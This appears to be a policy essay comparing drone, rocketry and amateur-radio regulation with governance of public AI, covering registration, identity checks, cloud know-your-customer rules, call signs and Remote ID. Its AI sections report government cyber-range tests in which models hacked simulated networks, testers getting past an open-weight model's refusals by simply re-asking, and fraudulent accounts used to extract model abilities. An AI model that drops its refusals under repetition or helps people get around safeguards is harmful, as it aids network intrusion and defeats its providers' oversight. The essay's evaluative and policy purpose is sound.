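# Lessons from Drone, Rocket and Amateur Radio Rules for Governing Widely Available AI

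## Three regulated hobbies and the AI question

Hobbyists who fly consumer drones, launch high-power model rockets or operate amateur ("ham") radio stations use equipment that can endanger strangers. Governments, manufacturers and clubs manage the risk with registration, exams, limits built into products, controls on materials and considerable social pressure. Federal agencies regulate all three hobbies in the United States, where the oldest of these arrangements dates to 1912.

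Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a related problem because anyone with an internet connection can now use systems that write software and answer technical questions, and the strongest can break into computer networks. Governments and AI companies must decide who may use which abilities, and on what terms. The hobbies provide a long record of how possible answers worked among ordinary people, most of whom meant no harm.

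### The hobbies and their regulators

A consumer drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a person flies from the ground with a handset or a phone. Most have a camera and satellite navigation and hold themselves steady, so a beginner can fly one within minutes. A falling drone can injure someone, but the greater fear is a collision with an aircraft carrying people. Aviation and drone groups told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, for *Transforming Aviation* (2026) that helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters often fly below 500 feet, in the same air as drones. They worry most about small drones, because a pilot can hardly see one coming.

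The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drones and requires operators to keep them in sight unless it grants a waiver. FAA forecasts cited by the Government Accountability Office put the recreational fleet at 1.87 million drones in 2025 and the commercial fleet at more than a million by the end of that year. Registrations are much lower, at 453,635 commercial and 371,334 recreational as of November 2025, according to the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers*. The recreational figures are not directly comparable because a hobbyist registers once, as a person, and may own several drones.

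A model rocket is a light tube of cardboard, wood or plastic that a small solid-fuel motor drives upward and a parachute brings back. High-power rockets use motors that exceed the model-rocket limits, and dealers sell those motors only to certified flyers. Most of these motors burn ammonium perchlorate composite propellant (APCP), a rubbery solid similar to the propellant in the Space Shuttle's boosters. A rocket whose parachute fails falls fast and nose-first. Motors occasionally burst on the pad, and their exhaust can ignite dry grass.

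Far fewer people fly hobby rockets than drones. The National Association of Rocketry (NAR), the older of two national bodies, has about 220 clubs. It gives its membership as over 8,000, though its president put active membership at over 9,000 (NAR, 2024). The other body, the Tripoli Rocketry Association, has members in the United States and 22 other countries. Membership rolls leave out schoolchildren who fly small rockets without joining a group, so they reflect the high-power end of the hobby better than the whole.

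Several organizations oversee rockets. The FAA governs flights, since large rockets cross airspace that aircraft use. The National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, writes safety codes for motors and launches, and Tripoli tests motors against one of them. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) regulates explosives, and for years it classified APCP as one, until the rocketry associations won a court case over it in 2009. The two associations also certify flyers at three levels, each allowing larger motors.

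Amateur radio operators use their own transmitters to talk or exchange data with one another, across town or across an ocean. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves, reserves the service for people who pursue radio, in its words, "solely with a personal aim and without pecuniary interest". The main danger is interference. A powerful or badly adjusted transmitter can drown out other signals, including those from ships or ambulances. Amateurs share all their frequencies, and they design, build and modify their own stations. The FCC's approval scheme for equipment generally does not cover their transmitters, so preventing interference depends in large part on the operator's competence. The FCC grants a licence only to people who pass an examination.

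The American Radio Relay League, the hobby's national association, counted 735,304 active US amateur radio licences held by individuals on 10 April 2026, just under half of them in the entry class. A licence lasts ten years, so the total includes people who lost interest years ago.

Radio was the first of the three hobbies to be regulated. Wireless telegraphy dates from the 1890s, and for some years the US government left it largely alone. According to OnAllBands, a website for radio amateurs, some amateurs interfered with naval signals. A 1906 conference in Berlin called on countries to license their stations, and the United States signed the treaty, but the Senate did not ratify it. The country then learned that it would not be invited to the next conference, in London in 1912, unless it accepted the Berlin terms. The sinking of the *Titanic* that April added to the pressure. The Radio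 Act, which took effect on 13 December 1912, required licences and confined most amateur stations to wavelengths below 200 metres.

Organised model rocketry began in 1957, when Harry Stine and his partner Orville Carlisle opened Model Missiles, Inc., which the Museum of Flight describes as the first manufacturer of model rockets and their motors. That year Stine also founded the National Association of Rocketry and wrote its safety code. Teenagers had been injuring themselves with home-made fuels, and factory-made motors meant they didn't have to mix their own.

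Drone regulation dates from 2015, when the FAA began requiring registration of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds. A court overturned the requirement for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it that December, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported. In all three hobbies, people already owned the equipment when the rules were introduced.

### One flight, five mechanisms

Suppose a woman buys a one-kilogram camera drone and takes it to a park two miles from an airport. Before she goes, she fills in a form on the FAA's website, receives a number and sticks it on the drone. This is registration, which records an owner, a device or an account without testing skill or intent.

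A few weeks later an estate agent offers to pay her for pictures of a house. To take the job, she must pass an exam for what the FAA calls a remote pilot certificate. This is a licence, meaning permission to do something otherwise forbidden, which an authority grants after a test or check and can take back. The FAA counted 481,760 certificated remote pilots in November 2025.

While it is in the air, her drone broadcasts its identity and position by radio. US rules have required this broadcast, known as Remote ID, since 2023, and the FAA has enforced them since March 2024. A police officer in the park can pick up the signal with a suitable phone app. Remote ID is a form of identification in use, meaning a signal or record that shows who is operating a device at the time. Radio amateurs have a much older version, the call sign, which is a unique code that comes with a licence. They must transmit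 it at the end of each communication and at least every ten minutes during one, as OnAllBands explains.

If a drone pilot steers toward a runway, a geofence may trigger a warning on her screen or stop the drone in mid-air, however hard she pushes the stick. A geofence is a software boundary at the edge of restricted airspace.

On Sundays she flies at a club field where nobody is supposed to fly over the car park. A newcomer who does is reprimanded, and one who keeps doing it loses his membership. This is a community norm, a standard of conduct that users teach and enforce among themselves without the force of law. Norms can be quite formal. Rocketry's safety codes contain about a dozen plain rules each, and according to NAR they come with every kit, engine and catalogue sold in the United States.

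These mechanisms differ in what they can do when something goes wrong. If a drone falls through a windscreen and its owner walks away, police can trace her through the number on the wreck, provided she registered and the label survived. Remote ID could have shown them where she was standing, but only if someone had a receiver running at the time. The FAA can suspend her certificate if she has one, but that threat doesn't deter people who never had one. A geofence stops a thief as well as an owner without needing to identify either, but it would not have prevented the crash if the car was outside the restricted zone. The club can discipline only its members.

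### Careless and deliberate misuse

Careless misuse is harm that comes from ignorance or inattention, as when a pilot does not know about the heliport behind the trees or a radio operator never checks what his home-built transmitter emits on neighbouring frequencies. Deliberate misuse is harm that the user intends, such as flying a drone at an airport to stop air traffic or jamming a rescue channel.

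Most of the rules for these hobbies mainly affect careless people. Registration gives an agency one chance to show a new owner the rules. Michael Huerta, who headed the FAA when drone registration began, said in a speech covered by The Robot Report that its purpose was safety and that drone enthusiasts needed to be brought into aviation's existing culture. An owner who wants to close an airport has no reason to register, and one who has registered can peel the number off the drone. An examination has the same weakness, because it teaches well-meaning candidates where the danger lies but malicious ones can pass it too.

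Amateur radio rules can still help expose deliberate misuse. The FCC forbids amateurs from sending false or deceptive signals, messages meant to help a crime, and codes or ciphers meant to hide what a message says. Anyone with a receiver can listen in, and the ban on ciphers keeps what they hear intelligible. A person planning a crime will not obey these rules, but breaking them makes him stand out, because everyone else on the band is giving a call sign and speaking in the clear.

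Some users fit neither description well. A pilot who knows he must keep his drone in sight, but lets it go behind a hill for a better picture, is neither ignorant nor malicious. Reminding him of the rule will not help, but a fair chance of getting caught might.

A rise in registrations shows that more people are willing to comply, which is relevant to carelessness. It is almost no evidence about the few who intend damage, since they are the least likely to register. A fall in accidents has the same limit. Any claim that a hobby's rules "worked" therefore needs to specify which kind of misuse went down.

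### AI capabilities within public reach

A widely accessible AI capability is something the public can get an AI system to do at little cost and without special status. Nearly all such capabilities are harmless or useful. A dangerous capability is the ability to give material help with serious harm, such as breaking into networks or making biological weapons. The same skill can often be used for good or harm. For example, a system that can find a flaw in a company's software can help the company fix it or help a criminal exploit it.

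How much control anyone keeps over an AI system depends on where it runs. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which the developer sets by training. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers. Users send requests over the internet, and the provider can see and refuse each one, close accounts, repair failed safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone with adequate hardware can download it, alter it and run it in private.

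In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes the benefits and risks of open release. Users of open-weight models can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work, and no company can change the version they use. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. But once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban anyone, or take the release back. The model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the open models AISI tested, occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

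The question has become pressing because AI models' hacking ability grew so fast during 2026. AISI measures this ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into and move through unaided. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

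AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and, unlike its predecessor, no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed each time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, The Next Web), which is less than the price of many consumer drones.

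Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. No security staff were watching the network, so the result does not show whether the models could have escaped notice. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly that of an intruder who already has a foothold. AISI also tested them without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. AISI still regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, and says the findings support OpenAI's rating of both as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top grade in the company's safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn that rating by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important real-world systems without human help.

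The missing safeguards matter most for the comparison with hobbies, because OpenAI can keep them in place only while it hosts the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with restrictions on hacking help, and offers a more permissive version to approved security professionals through its Daybreak programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described a similar arrangement in August, with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders. Such a scheme is usually called trusted access, and it works much like a licence, with OpenAI as the issuing authority.

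Open-weight models trail hosted models, and the delay gives defenders time to prepare. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models, performed about as well on its cyber tests as hosted models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In a joint assessment in the summer of 2026, AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, also trails the leading American hosted models.

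A downloadable model with skill similar to GPT-6.2 Astra's would arrive between March and June 2027 if it followed Astra's November 2026 launch by four to seven months. AISI does not make this forecast, and it cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the sharp advances that hosted models have made since April 2026. If they can, anyone with the hardware will be able to run a similarly skilled model on a private machine, where no provider can refuse a request or close an account.

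## Registration: recording who owns the device

Registration is the lightest of the mechanisms because it only produces a list of owners. Its usefulness depends on how many owners register and what officials can do with the list. The American drone registry has run for almost eleven years and provides some evidence on both points, though less than one might expect.

### The 2015 rule

The FAA built the registry in about three months, before Christmas 2015. In *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015), the FAA estimated that hobbyists had flown some 200,000 small drones in the United States in 2014, and it expected shops to sell 1.6 million more in 2015, about half of them in the last quarter. Reports of potentially unsafe flights had more than doubled since February. Federal law already required owners to register any aircraft before flying it, but the only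 procedure was on paper and designed for conventional aeroplanes, and the FAA had never made model-aircraft hobbyists use it. The new rule let owners of small drones register on a website. The FAA published it on 16 December without first seeking public comment on the text, and it took effect on 21 December.

Registration covered drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds at take-off, including anything attached to them. A hobbyist gave her name, address and email, paid $5, and received one number to put on every drone she owned. Someone flying for business paid $5 for each drone and also listed its make, model and serial number. Owners had to renew every three years, and a child under 13 needed somebody older to register for them. Because hobbyists registered themselves rather than each drone, their drones were later very hard to count.

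The FAA wanted the rule for two main purposes, tracing owners after a crash and putting the safety rules in front of newcomers.

People who wrote to the agency beforehand proposed exempting drones below weights ranging from 60 grams to 150 pounds. Crop-dusting pilots in Colorado wanted no exemption, because a mallard duck can break the windscreen of their aircraft, while another commenter proposed the weight of a mallard as the limit. Members of the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the national club for model flyers, thought their 80-year safety record should exempt them altogether. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued that weight was the wrong measure, since a smaller drone is better at "surreptitious surveillance". The FAA set the limit at 250 grams, near the strict end of the proposals.

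The FAA considered making shops register each drone at the point of sale, but gave way when manufacturers and retailers called this too onerous. The duty fell on the buyer instead, and manufacturers promised to support the effort. This account comes from a 2020 review by the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), an independent body that advises government agencies. Congress received the review with the FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). NAPA found that very few manufacturers mentioned registration on the box or on a slip inside it, and that online marketplaces often failed to mention it too. A law required manufacturers to supply a safety statement with each drone, but the FAA had not enforced it. Many buyers presumably did not know they had to register.

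### Taylor v. Huerta

The first serious threat to the registry came from John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in Washington, DC, who petitioned the federal appeals court there to strike the rule down. He relied on a 2012 law in which Congress had told the FAA that it "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The ban protected hobbyists only if they flew purely for recreation, followed the safety guidelines of a national club, kept the aircraft to 55 pounds or less, gave way to crewed aircraft, and notified the airport before flying within five miles of it.

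In May 2017 the court agreed with Taylor. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote the opinion, which rejected the FAA's argument that registration served the law's broader aim of improving aviation safety. Congress could change the ban, he wrote: "Perhaps Congress should do so. Perhaps not," as quoted by Courthouse News. Until it did, the court had to follow the text of the statute.

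The ruling was narrower than the headlines suggested. In *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, which rejected a second challenge by the same hobbyist, Chief Judge Garland (2018) explained that the rule's fault was that it covered every model aircraft, including those that met the five conditions. In August 2017 the court had refused to hold the FAA in contempt for continuing to register hobbyists who did not meet those conditions.

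The FAA offered the others their money back (Vanian 2017, *Here's How to Get Your Drone Money Back From the FAA*). The business aviation group NBAA (2017) added that the agency would also delete the owner's name and address from the registry. On 12 December 2017 President Trump signed the annual defence bill, which included a section restoring the registration requirement for all drones (Roberson 2017, *New Drone Provisions Enacted Through National Defense Legislation*). Congress repealed the 2012 ban the following year.

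Nobody in this dispute had to show that registration made flying safer. The court decided who had the power to require it, and Congress then granted that power.

### How many owners registered?

In 2018 Congress ordered the NAPA study to find out whether the registry worked. A panel of five experts oversaw the study, and their staff read documents and interviewed more than 40 people from the FAA, Congress, other agencies, trade associations and elsewhere. The staff did not survey drone owners or inspect drones, so the study is a careful reworking of numbers the FAA already had.

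In February 2020 the FAA's registry held about 1.1 million recreational registrations, but its forecasters estimated that there were 1.54 million recreational drones, 40% more. The FAA attributed half of the 440,000 difference to registered hobbyists who owned more than one drone, and between a quarter and a half to people who had not registered. By that estimate, unregistered owners had 110,000 to 220,000 drones, or 7% to 14% of the recreational total.

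NAPA considered this a substantial shortfall and thought the true shortfall was probably larger. Little evidence supports the rates of 86% to 93%, though many regulators would consider such rates a great success, especially for a rule that most buyers never saw on the box.

The total number of drones is itself a guess. The FAA based it on industry reports and a survey by the Academy of Model Aeronautics of its own members, who are not typical buyers, and manufacturers refused to disclose how many units they sold. While NAPA was finishing its report, the FAA cut its estimate of the excess from 40% to 34%. The split of the excess between the two explanations is even less certain. At the low end, they account for only three-quarters of it, leaving 110,000 drones unexplained.

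The assumption about how many drones each hobbyist owned matters most. Attributing 220,000 extra drones to 1.1 million registered hobbyists implies that each owned 1.2 on average. If the true average had been 1.4, they would have owned all 1.54 million drones and nobody would have been breaking the rule. When the FAA surveyed registered hobbyists about 2025, it found that they flew around three drones each in the weight range the rule covers. People still registered in 2025 were probably keener than the average owner in 2020, so that figure can't replace the old one, but it suggests that either the FAA had badly underestimated the number of drones or many people on its list had stopped flying.

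The FAA assumed that commercial drone owners complied fully, but nobody had tested this. NAPA objected that the FAA had estimated sales of more than 600,000 commercial drones in 2016 alone, while the registry held only 400,000 in early 2020. That estimate was a forecast from December 2015, and the FAA warned in a footnote that it assumed a "largely unconstrained operating environment", so the objection is weaker than it sounds. Still, even a little non-compliance among commercial owners would change the total a good deal, as the table shows. The first row is NAPA's estimate, and each other row changes one input.

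| Assumption | Unregistered drones |
|---|---|
| NAPA's estimate, recreational drones only | 110,000 to 220,000 |
| Recreational drones exceed registrations by 34% instead of 40% | 93,500 to 187,000 |
| Registered hobbyists own 1.4 drones each | None |
| One commercial drone in ten is unregistered | About 44,000 more |
| One commercial drone in three is unregistered | About 200,000 more |

In 2020 nobody knew the compliance rate to within a factor of several. NAPA's most damaging finding may be that the FAA was not trying to find out. No office had the job of tracking compliance, and the agency's forecasters were improving their market forecasts without applying what they learned to the registry.

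In its July 2021 reply, the FAA accepted nine of the panel's 19 recommendations in full and three in part, and did not accept the other seven. It told Congress that it closely tracked registrations, each of which was "an act of compliance". That is true, but the number of registrations doesn't show the compliance rate unless the number of owners required to register is also known. The agency added that publishing compliance trends was a long-term goal and would be counterproductive before Remote ID was in place.

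Recreational drone registrations since 2015 have passed 1.66 million, but in its 2026 forecast the FAA counts about 323,000 current registrants for 2025, down from 392,000 the year before. The agency's public page showed 371,334 in November 2025. In an average month of 2025, 4,782 hobbyists joined the registry and 7,689 cancelled or let their registration lapse.

The FAA suspects that people who took up drones during the pandemic are moving on to other hobbies. The collapse in small drone imports since 2023 is consistent with this. But someone who still flies every weekend and never renewed their registration would look the same in the data. The FAA's survey can't separate the two groups because it samples from the registry, which leaves out people whose registrations have lapsed.

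The agency's estimate of the recreational fleet is circular in the same way. It multiplies the number of registrants by the average number of drones each one reports, which by its account comes to 1.59 million, but the averages it gives multiply out to a little under a million. Its low and high estimates for 2025 are 0.41 million and 1.93 million. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the estimate, because the range is so wide and the central figure excludes unregistered owners.

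### What the registry has been good for

The registry's clearest success has been as a mailing list. During the California wildfires of June 2016 and November 2018, and around Hurricane Matthew in October 2016, the FAA used it to send owners frequent warnings to stay out of the air. The agency did the same for the Super Bowl and the World Series. A drone over a wildfire can ground the aircraft that are dropping water on it, so a warning is useful even if it reaches only some careless owners in time. NAPA judged this use of the registry a success but noted that unregistered owners get no warning. No one knows how many flights the messages prevented.

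The registry did far worse at tracing people. In 2018 the FAA logged 2,428 drone events, most of them unconfirmed sightings, and obtained information about the operator in 77, or about 3%. The rate was low because nobody can read a number on the side of a small drone 300 feet up, so the number helps only when somebody recovers the drone. The panel concluded that registration was necessary for accountability but far from sufficient. The FAA introduced Remote ID to address this problem.

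Even when police had a registration number, they could not look up the owner themselves. The FAA kept them out of the database because it contained children's details, so an officer had to telephone one of 13 federal agents who covered the whole country and also worked on drug smuggling. Police organisations called the process slow and burdensome.

The panel compared all this with the federal registry for lorries, which had higher compliance. Inspectors check that registry when lorries pull into weigh stations, so an unregistered haulier runs into trouble in the ordinary course of business. Drones have no weigh station. When the FAA did come across an unregistered flyer, it generally responded with counselling and kept fines for serious cases, such as flying near crowds or interfering with other aircraft. That is a sensible way to treat people who didn't know the rule, and it gives everybody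 else very little reason to hurry. (NAPA also floated a software lock that would keep a drone on the ground until its owner had registered, and the FAA declined to pursue it.)

### Britain lowers the threshold

A weight limit encourages manufacturers to build just below it. DJI, the largest drone maker, designed its Mini range to weigh 249 grams, one gram under the American limit. These are capable camera drones, and a hobbyist in the United States can fly one without registering. The FAA estimates that Americans had about 885,000 drones under the limit in 2025, down from 1.4 million in 2023. Most are probably toys. The agency has no registry of these drones, so it bases its estimate on import records and an assumption that a drone lasts about three years.

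Since 1 January 2026, Britain has required anyone flying a drone of 100 grams or more to have a Flyer ID, which the Civil Aviation Authority issues to people who pass a free online theory test. The previous threshold was 250 grams. The authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* estimated that the change would affect up to 500,000 flyers and noted that it would cover some of the most popular drones.

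Registration is a separate step, in which the person responsible for the drone obtains an Operator ID. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Getting what you need to fly legally*, this ID is compulsory from 250 grams, or from 100 grams if the drone has a camera. The pilot of a 150-gram drone without a camera must pass a test, but its owner does not have to register. The British rule thus treats the ability to film people as a reason to record who is responsible, which is close to what the privacy campaigners urged the FAA to do in 2015.

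The new burden in 2026 was therefore mainly the theory test, which up to half a million people who had been flying legally without it now had to pass. The number who passed would reveal more about compliance than anything in the American record, provided that somebody also counts those who didn't.

### Citizens Band radio

Registration can fail completely, as it did with Citizens Band (CB) radio. CB is a set of short-range voice channels that the FCC opened to the general public, so that people could talk by radio without studying for an amateur examination. Users had to apply for a licence and identify themselves on the air with a call sign. Applicants sat no test, so the licence was in substance a register of users.

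The system worked while CB was a minor service. After the oil embargo of 1973 and the introduction of a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lorry drivers used CB to tell one another where to find fuel and where the police were waiting, and within a few years it had become a national craze. A driver warning others about a speed trap did not want to broadcast a code that led to his name and address. Users made up nicknames, known as handles, and many never applied for a licence. The FCC had far too few staff to pursue them. Congress changed the law in 1982 so that the agency could authorise CB use without individual licences, and the FCC dropped them in 1983.

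The government kept its limits on transmitter power and its technical standards for radios, which it could enforce against a fairly small number of manufacturers. Anyone who bought an approved radio and followed the rules could now use it legally, and the government no longer knew who these users were.

CB radio licensing collapsed even though the paperwork was not especially hard. An unlicensed set worked exactly as well as a licensed one, and the odds of getting caught were tiny. Both things are also true of an unregistered drone, yet drone registration has survived, though weakly. A large part of the reason is probably that many otherwise law-abiding CB users wanted to be anonymous, while most people filming a beach from the air have nothing to hide. This is a concern for any plan to register people for an activity they would rather keep private.

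### Identity checks on AI accounts

People often ask AI chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and a good many would stop if they had to show a passport first.

Registration is easier to enforce for a hosted model than for a drone or a CB radio, because the provider can refuse service to anyone who doesn't register, without involving the police or marking a device. The drone registry worked best as a way to reach users, and the provider of a hosted model can already do that by putting a warning in the chat window when it matters. The hard part of registering AI users is establishing whether the name on the account is real.

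Most AI accounts require only an email address or phone number, plus a payment card for paid versions. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a stricter check for developers who connect their own software to its models. To use some of its most advanced models, they had to have someone present a government-issued identity document, which could be used to verify only one organisation in any 90 days. This limit is aimed at banned customers who return under another name. The FAA's registry has no similar limit, because the agency uses it to find people and rarely to keep them out.

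Light checks do little against an organised effort. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract its models' abilities. A document check would have made that slower and more expensive, though a determined group can buy stolen identities or pay people to lend theirs. Because the expense rises with the number of accounts, identity checks hinder deliberate misuse that depends on thousands of accounts but do little to stop a criminal who needs only one.

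The privacy objection to registration is much stronger for AI than it was for drones. The FAA holds a name, an address and a number. An AI company that verifies identity can connect a passport to a record of everything its owner has asked, which would interest thieves, divorce lawyers and governments. In April 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that even the FAA's drone website lacked sufficient security controls. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an attack on an outside contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. A universal identity check would most harm people who have no identity documents or who have reason to fear their governments.

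Defenders of identity checks can reply in part that an outside firm can examine the document and tell the AI company only yes or no, so that the passport and the conversations are never stored together. But the Discord case shows the weakness of relying on contractors. A better reply is to check fewer people. Hardly anyone needs help breaking into networks, so a company can ask for documents only from those who do, without checking anyone else. Trusted access works this way and, like a weight threshold, tempts users to stay just below it.

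### Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

None of this covers a person running an open-weight model, who needs no account with the company that made it. But the largest of these models need expensive hardware, which many users rent by the hour from a cloud provider, so some policymakers would have the provider do the identity check. The idea comes from banking, where know-your-customer checks require a bank to establish who its clients are before it moves their money.

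The United States has come close to adopting such a rule. In January 2021, on his last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft one for foreign customers of American cloud companies, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who were training very large AI models. The department published a proposal covering both in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to collect and verify details such as a customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked the Biden order but left his own in place. The Commerce Department had not yet finalized the proposal.

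The proposal applied only to foreigners, but a company can't tell which of its customers are foreign without asking all of them, so American customers would have faced questions too. The privacy objection therefore applies here as well, though less strongly, because a cloud provider doesn't normally look at what its customers run.

The reporting duty also doesn't match the danger that open-weight models now pose. It covered the training of very large models, which takes enormous computing power and is hard to disguise. Using a finished model takes far less. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the British test network cost $168, and a downloaded model of similar skill, if one arrives, might cost about the same to run. A charge of that size would look like a small business renting a server for the weekend. The provider would know the customer's name, if the customer had given a real one, but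 would have no particular reason to look at it until after the damage was done.

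## Call signs and Remote ID: identifying the operator in use

To connect a registered name with an act, somebody has to see the act, find a mark that leads to an entry in the registry, and establish that the person listed there was at the controls. The American drone registry usually failed for lack of a readable mark. Radio regulators had faced the same problem decades earlier, since a voice on the air could come from any of thousands of stations. They required every operator to give an identifying code, or call sign, while transmitting.

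### The call sign rules

A typical call sign is W1AW, which belongs to the headquarters station of the American Radio Relay League (ARRL). Part 97 of the federal communications rules requires amateurs to give their call signs at least every ten minutes, so someone who tunes in halfway through a conversation waits at most ten minutes to hear one. The operator must send the call sign on the channel in use, in a form that listeners can follow, such as spoken English or Morse code. Morse sent by a machine may not exceed 20 words a minute.

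A call sign identifies a station, which more than one person may use, so Part 97 makes the licence holder and the person at the controls equally responsible. The FCC presumes they are the same person unless the station's records show otherwise. A guest who holds a higher class of licence than the host must add their own call sign after the host's.

Anyone can look up a licence holder's name in the FCC's online records. Each licence also shows the holder's postal and email addresses, and holders must keep all these details current. The FCC can revoke a licence if its messages to the holder can't be delivered because the holder gave a wrong address.

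The ban on ciphers keeps the rest of a transmission intelligible. It grew out of an older international rule, quoted in the Federal Register (2006), that required amateurs in different countries to use plain language and to limit themselves to technical tests and personal remarks too unimportant to send by the public telephone or telegraph. In 2003 a world radio conference replaced that wording with a ban on encoding messages to hide their meaning, with an exception for some control signals. Part 97 follows the newer wording, which has to depend on the purpose of the encoding because Morse and every digital mode that amateurs use are codes.

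Listeners can't easily judge a sender's purpose, though. In 2019 New York University asked the FCC to declare that the ban also covers messages that listeners cannot readily decode over the air, whatever the sender intended, according to ARRL's *FCC Asked to Clarify Amateur Rules Governing Encrypted or Encoded Messages* (2019). Some amateurs send email by radio in compressed formats that a third party struggles to read. ARRL opposed the petition as vague and likely to weaken the existing ban, which ARRL supports even for emergency traffic. Both sides wanted listeners to be able to follow what they heard, but they disagreed over whether a message that is merely difficult to read breaks the rule.

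The call sign system depends on the operator's cooperation, because a transmitter works just as well without a call sign or with a stolen one. Volunteers who monitor the bands provide some help, and a long transmission gives people with directional antennas time to find its source. A dishonest amateur can still leave out the call sign, but other people listening expect to hear one.

### What a drone broadcasts

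Under Remote ID, the drone, rather than the pilot, transmits the identification. Congress told the FAA in 2016 to develop a way of identifying drones and their operators from a distance. The agency's first proposal, in December 2019, would have required drones both to broadcast their positions by radio and to send them over the internet to private companies, which would have logged them for the FAA. The FAA received about 53,000 comments. The final rule of January 2021 kept the radio broadcast and dropped the internet connection.

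A drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts the following from take-off to shutdown:

- its serial number
- its latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity
- the latitude, longitude and altitude of the control station, which in practice means the pilot
- the time
- whether the drone is in an emergency, such as a low battery

CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, gives the technical minimums. The drone must send at least one message a second. The positions it reports for itself and the pilot must be accurate to within 100 feet 95% of the time. It must test its own equipment before each flight and must not take off if the broadcast isn't working, and its maker must design it to resist tampering. If the broadcast fails in the air, the pilot has to land as soon as practicable.

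The Remote ID signal travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth on frequencies that need no licence, so an ordinary phone with a free app can receive it. This makes receivers cheap but limits the range. The rule sets no minimum distance and only requires makers to design for as much range as the radio rules allow. Tyler Brennan, who challenged the rule in court, put the range at about a mile. Engineers have not settled how far the signal carries in practice. *Field Evaluation of Remote Identification Broadcast Performance*, a study of add-on transmitters, describes their performance in real flying conditions as not yet thoroughly characterised. If Brennan's figure is right, covering New York City's roughly 300 square miles of land would take more than a hundred receivers, and tall buildings would raise that number.

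Owners of older and home-made drones needed some way to comply, so the rule allows three.

| How the pilot complies | Position given for the person on the ground | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with built-in Remote ID | Pilot's position, updated throughout the flight | Pilot may not disable the broadcast |
| Add-on module fixed to an older drone | Take-off point only | Pilot must keep the drone in sight |
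| No Remote ID | None | Drone and pilot stay inside an FAA-recognised identification area |

The identification areas are fixed sites, often the fields of model aircraft clubs, and only community organisations and educational institutions can apply for one. The module's weakness is that it broadcasts the takeoff point, so the police cannot use it to find a pilot who has since walked behind a building. The eCFR's *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules* does not require a more precise location for the pilot, and the FAA accepted this as a reasonable limit on equipment for retrofitting.

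The FAA's Remote ID rule covers only drones that must be registered or that owners have registered anyway, so a hobbyist flying an unregistered 249-gram camera drone does not have to broadcast anything. Manufacturers had to build Remote ID into new drones from September 2022, and pilots had to comply from September 2023. The FAA delayed enforcement until 16 March 2024 because it recognised that many pilots could not meet the deadline.

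### From a serial number to a name

Suppose a police officer outside a stadium sees a drone overhead and opens a Remote ID app. The app shows the drone's serial number and the pilot's location on a map. The location is often enough, since the officer can walk over and talk to the pilot. If the pilot has left, the officer needs a name, which the broadcast doesn't include.

The FAA registry holds the owner's name. Under the Remote ID rule, hobbyists still register themselves and pay once, but according to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones* they must now list the serial number of each drone that has built-in Remote ID, and of each Remote ID module. A correctly listed serial number identifies one owner, who may have lent the drone to someone else.

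GAO's *Drones* (June 2024) examined how well police could use Remote ID. GAO auditors interviewed 23 law enforcement and drone groups, chosen largely because they had served on FAA advisory committees. GAO said that the sample could not represent police forces in general. If anything, people who serve on drone committees should know more about drones than the average officer. Even so, the local, state and tribal agencies GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation, and said that the FAA had sent them nothing on the subject. One local force thought it might help but did not know how to use it. One large city's police department had expected direct access to owners' names once the rule took effect, but had none.

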